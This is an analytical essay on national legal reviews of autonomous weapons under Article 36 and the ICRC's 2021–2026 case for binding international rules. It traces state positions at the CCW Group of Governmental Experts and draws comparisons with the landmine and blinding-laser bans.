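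In late 2018 the ICRC brought representatives of 13 countries to Australia for a three-day seminar on Article 36 and new weapons. Patrick Griffiths, in The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019), describes it as an opportunity for countries in the region to learn from one another. Griffiths writes that the ICRC, in its conversations with governments, had identified practices such as starting reviews early and giving military lawyers technical training in the systems they examine. In the Asia-Pacific, only Australia and New Zealand were on record as conducting reviews, so most of the region's governments had little published practice to share. Griffiths argues that cooperation could make reviews better and cheaper, which matters when complex weapons require expensive tests.

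In a progress report, the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2019) concluded that too few states had review mechanisms and that too little was known about how they carried out reviews. It promised that an updated edition of the Guide would support further exchanges.

That edition has taken a long time. In 2017 the ICRC described the update as "ongoing" and planned to cover new technologies. In July 2019 Griffiths wrote that it was "on the way". In 2024 the ICRC's *Weapons and international humanitarian law* reported that it had "decided to embark on a project to update the guide", which sounds more like a new project than the end of the old one. The ICRC does not appear to have published the new edition by early December 2026, and Buchan's 2026 article still relies on the 2006 edition. Governments have therefore had many ICRC statements about autonomous weapons, but no revised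 guide that turns them into step-by-step instructions for reviewers.

Australia has since organized some of this exchange, convening expert meetings on the review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024. *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts from Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States attended the second. Government experts described their national practices, and participants worked on elements of good practice. A third meeting, in Geneva in March 2025, again included voluntary presentations by governments (*Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2025). The American attendance in 2024 suggests that a state can reject a customary duty and still be willing to compare methods. But Wolf and colleagues describe the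 participants as "like-minded", and the governments with the most to learn are probably those that do not yet review weapons.

The latest available count of states that review weapons is the 2019 estimate of fewer than 20 in Griffiths's article. The estimate may miss governments that review weapons secretly, and it does not measure the quality of the reviews. Wolf and colleagues give no number for 2024 but describe the practice as "far from universal".

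## The case for binding rules beyond national reviews, 2021–2026

The ICRC had asked for international limits on autonomous weapons since 2015, but until 2021 it had not settled whether these should be binding rules, policy standards or shared practices. An agreed way of reviewing weapons might have counted as a shared practice. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) announced that it was convinced the limits should be new, legally binding rules.

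### Two prohibitions and a set of restrictions

The ICRC wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. States could use other autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. They could not use them against a bus that an army borrows to carry troops, because the bus is a lawful target only while the army is using it. States would also have to limit how long and over what area the weapons operate, and keep them away from civilians. An operator would have to be able to step in and switch them off.

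These conditions were close to what armed forces already did. In 2021 most autonomous weapons ran in autonomous mode only briefly and in places without civilians, and almost all had a human supervisor. The ICRC knew of none in use against people except landmines. But it pointed to growing military interest in mobile weapons that would search wider areas, including cities, for more kinds of target. That interest was a reason to doubt that militaries would keep restraining themselves without a treaty.

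In its 2021 position, the ICRC mentioned legal reviews mainly to explain why opaque software is a problem. If nobody can tell how a weapon selects its targets, neither the reviewer nor the commander can judge whether it is lawful. The ICRC also listed technical standards for testing and verification, and good practice guidance, among the measures that could complement binding rules.

Six months later, the ICRC used its *Views and Recommendations for the Sixth Review Conference* (2021) to urge the CCW parties to set out a path to binding rules, for example by deciding to negotiate a new protocol. In a separate part of the paper, it called assessing the legality of new weapons "vitally important" and restated the duty to do so. There it requested a mechanism to monitor military uses of new technology, perhaps a committee or an expert panel, but did not ask governments to exchange reviews or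 conduct them by a common standard.

The omission is a little odd, because in the same paper the ICRC asked states to share their national policies on anti-vehicle mines and lasers, and their good practices on unexploded munitions. The ICRC may have been leaving the subject to the new edition of its Guide, which it said was under way.

### Why the ICRC thinks reviews are not enough

The ICRC made its full argument for binding rules in its October 2025 position paper. Most of the limits it wants are based on existing law, so a rigorous review should already impose many of them. But states disagree about what that law requires of autonomous weapons, and the law does not answer every humanitarian and ethical question. The ICRC therefore considers reviews essential but "not a substitute" for internationally agreed limits.

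The claim that rigorous reviews should already impose many of the limits is convincing for unpredictable weapons. Customary law bans weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and the ICRC says that using a weapon without being able to predict its output is like "blind firing". A reviewer who cannot work out what will trigger a strike should refuse approval, even without a new treaty.

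It is less convincing for weapons that target people. The ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating international humanitarian law. A sensor may not be able to distinguish a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender from one preparing to fire. That risk is a good reason for caution, but it does not make a weapon unlawful in every circumstance. One careful reviewer might reject the weapon while another approves it for a closed military zone, even though wounded or surrendering soldiers could be there too.

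Sharing and standardizing legal reviews would help a good deal with the uneven quality of national reviews. Common minimum tests would improve the weakest ones, and if a government disclosed why it had rejected a weapon, others would find it harder to approve the same weapon carelessly. However, neither measure would help in a country that conducts no reviews.

Disagreement about the law is a more serious difficulty. One example in the ICRC's paper is the white flag. Canada and the United States are among the states that treat it as a request to negotiate, while Belgium and France treat it as surrender. If a manufacturer trained a weapon to hold fire at a white flag, reviewers in those countries might disagree about what the feature was for.

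States also disagree about what counts as one attack. Suppose an army sends loitering munitions against an air defense network, and one of the radars stands beside an apartment building. The expected civilian deaths might be excessive relative to the value of destroying that radar, but not relative to the value of disabling the whole network. Ten states, including Australia, France, Germany and the United Kingdom, have emphasized that military advantage should be assessed for the attack as a whole. The ICRC treats each engagement as a separate attack, but allows the wider advantage to count if the strikes form part of a concerted operation with defined limits.

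A common review form could ensure that every reviewer asked these questions, but it would not establish which answers were right. Common criteria could, but states would have to settle the same legal disagreements that make a treaty difficult in order to write them. Standardizing reviews would then be nearly the same task as negotiating limits, and the main difference would be whether the result was binding. A few like-minded governments could probably agree on voluntary criteria fairly quickly, but governments that disagreed would not join.

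The 2025 paper offers the least support for the claim that existing law leaves humanitarian and ethical questions open, because it explicitly excludes ethics, accountability and proliferation. The ICRC gives fuller reasons in other documents. In 2021 it objected that autonomous weapons in effect replace human decisions about life and death with sensor, software and machine processes. In August 2026 it added that police might use anti-personnel versions and that armed groups might acquire or modify them.

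Better reviews could do little about these concerns. A review establishes whether one state can lawfully use a weapon, and even a perfect review would not stop an armed group from copying the weapon. A treaty might not stop the group either, but it could reduce the number of such weapons that states develop. A reviewer can consider ethics through the Martens clause, but the Guide provides no test for doing so.

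The ICRC's conclusion therefore follows, mostly because states disagree about the law, but a treaty would not replace reviews. Someone would still have to decide whether people could "sufficiently" understand a particular weapon, and the ICRC suggests only that users should be able to predict its effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". Two parties to the treaty could still disagree about whether a munition that misidentifies 1 object in 20 meets that standard. The treaty on cluster munitions, which the ICRC cites as a model, is much easier to apply. One of its exclusions requires a weapon to have fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to engage a single target object and fitted with electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features, all of which a reviewer can check.

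The ICRC later reissued the paper with editorial changes but kept its argument about legal reviews intact. The new executive summary calls for binding rules and does not mention reviews. The earlier version warned that time was running out to regulate these weapons before they were developed and used. The ICRC replaced this with a warning that emerging patterns "may become difficult to reverse", which is more realistic because armies already use these weapons.

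### The case for relying on existing law

Russia rejected new restrictions on autonomous weapons at a September 2026 meeting to prepare for the CCW's Seventh Review Conference. In the United Nations' automatic transcript of the meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the Russian delegation argues that IHL already applies in full and that it has seen no convincing case for preventive restrictions or prohibitions. It also sees humanitarian advantages in the weapons and would let each state decide how to exercise human control. The delegation mainly defends existing law and offers no proposal for improving reviews.

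The United States and India came closer to arguing for existing law with better reviews. The American delegation wanted more work on how IHL applies to these weapons and on when and how states should review modified systems. It also proposed voluntary exchanges of practice to inform any future instrument and build confidence in the meantime. India wanted a forum where states could explain how they were implementing the agreed principles and exchange best practices. Neither country ruled out an instrument, according to the United Nations transcript.

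The case for this approach is stronger than Russia's statement suggests. The ICRC itself accepts that existing law prohibits some autonomous weapons. The international lawyer Nasu, whom the ICRC cites, argues that deploying autonomous weapons without an appropriate ability to identify and spare victims of war would go against the ban on denying quarter (fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors). If so, a reviewer could test for that ability and reject weapons that lack it.

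Reviews can also be more precise than a general rule. A rule that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would prohibit their use against civilian pickup trucks that fighters had fitted with machine guns, even in an empty desert. A reviewer could allow that use and prohibit others. A treaty also does not bind states that stay out of it, whereas the United States has offered to exchange review practices.

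All this depends on states reviewing weapons carefully, which few are known to do, and being willing to disclose their findings, which none is required to do. The United States offered to exchange review practices but did not promise to disclose its reviewers' conclusions about particular weapons.

Supporters of autonomous weapons also argue that the weapons may comply with IHL better than people do. The ICRC replies that people are responsible for the attack in both cases, so the proper comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who launch a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit. That is a fair correction, but it does not settle which approach causes less harm. The answer could well differ between a ship's missile defenses and a munition searching a town.

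### What landmines and blinding lasers show

The ICRC's other reply draws on the history of landmines, which it describes as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. States restricted landmines in a CCW protocol in 1980, then added requirements in 1996 such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. Most states still found this inadequate for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. The ICRC credits the ban with a vast decrease in mine victims.

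The landmine case is good evidence that detailed conditions on use can fail where a ban does better. It is weaker evidence about legal reviews, because the rules that proved inadequate were themselves treaty rules. By 1997, Article 36 had existed for two decades without solving the problem, but it applies to new weapons, and many of the mines were old.

The landmine ban has also come under strain. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in 2026 that European countries had recently withdrawn from it over Russian threats. The ICRC's *Working paper* (2025) reported that civilian casualties from manufactured and improvised landmines had risen dramatically in recent years. So a binding rule can fail when a government feels threatened enough, although a voluntary review standard would presumably be even easier to abandon.

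The ICRC cites CCW Protocol IV as an example of acting in time. The protocol banned lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had fielded them, and the ICRC argues that this timing made full compliance possible. The ban is narrow, and militaries have continued to develop lasers that temporarily dazzle people or damage equipment.

The comparison works quite well for autonomous weapons that target people, if armies still use none apart from mines, but not for air defenses and loitering munitions, which are already in service. For those, the ICRC is asking states to give up or restrict something they have, as they did with landmines.

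### Legal reviews in the 2026 text

From 2024 to 2026 the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) worked on a set of elements for a possible instrument, without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025) was the December 2025 version of these elements, and all of its wording would stay provisional until the group agreed on everything.

Part of that draft listed measures for states to take "in addition to their legal obligations". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted those words deleted because Article 36 already makes weapons reviews a legal obligation. The objection is sensible, since a government could later cite a text that presents reviews as optional as evidence that it has no duty to conduct them.

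The ICRC responded to the next draft in August. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. It asked states to keep the requirements that weapons be tested and evaluated, including in realistic and variable environments, and that they identify, select and engage targets with adequate predictability and reliability. It also proposed adding a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature. Earlier versions of the chair's text had included that limit.

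The August paper does not mention legal reviews, but the ICRC still seems to have supported them. It urged states to adopt the complete set of elements, and the draft appears to have included reviews. Armenia welcomed that a revised version kept the reviews, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the session on 3 September. The testing requirements would also give reviewers much of the evidence they need.

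Much of the late bargaining was about how binding the text sounded. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, removed one paragraph because some delegations objected to "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening obligations states already had. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which dealt partly with manufacturing. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said it could join the consensus only on the understanding that the elements created no new legal obligations.

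The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Days later, France listed legal reviews of modified systems among the subjects missing from it, and the United States said the group had not had time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. The group had already called for repeat reviews in 2018, in qualified terms, but eight years later states could not agree on them, though they are the part of the review process that matters most for software.

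### The dispute over the next mandate

The GGE asked the Seventh Review Conference, in November 2026, to endorse the elements and decide by consensus what the group should do next. According to WILPF, a women's peace organization, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text had risen from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March. By August, Stop Killer Robots counted 66 CCW parties among them, just over half of the convention's 128.

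Under a consensus rule, however, a majority cannot outvote the rest. Austria, South Africa, Switzerland and Panama called for a negotiating mandate at the September meeting. Russia wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion, and India wanted it to continue deliberating. The United States asked for several years and more sessions but did not say that the group should negotiate a treaty. France favored negotiations but would accept another mandate that everyone could support. According to the United Nations transcript, Panama doubted that repeating ten years of discussion was worth the cost. It proposed a maximum of five meeting days if the mandate stayed much the same.

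Le Poidevin reported that In den Bosch had warned earlier in the year that some countries might pursue a separate treaty outside the CCW if CCW members could not agree. The 1997 landmine ban came about this way. South Africa wanted negotiations but cautioned against moving them outside the CCW because it feared that splitting the discussion across several forums would deepen divisions.

On 13 November, the ICRC (2026) published its recommendations for the conference. Five days later, its *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states could not wait any longer if they wanted people to keep real control over the use of force.

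Whether governments had a mandate to negotiate or only to discuss mattered less for legal reviews than for the proposed prohibitions. Under either mandate, experts could work out when a software update requires a new review, and governments could meanwhile share how they conduct reviews. But a discussion group could only recommend an answer, and a government that found repeat reviews too slow or expensive could ignore it.
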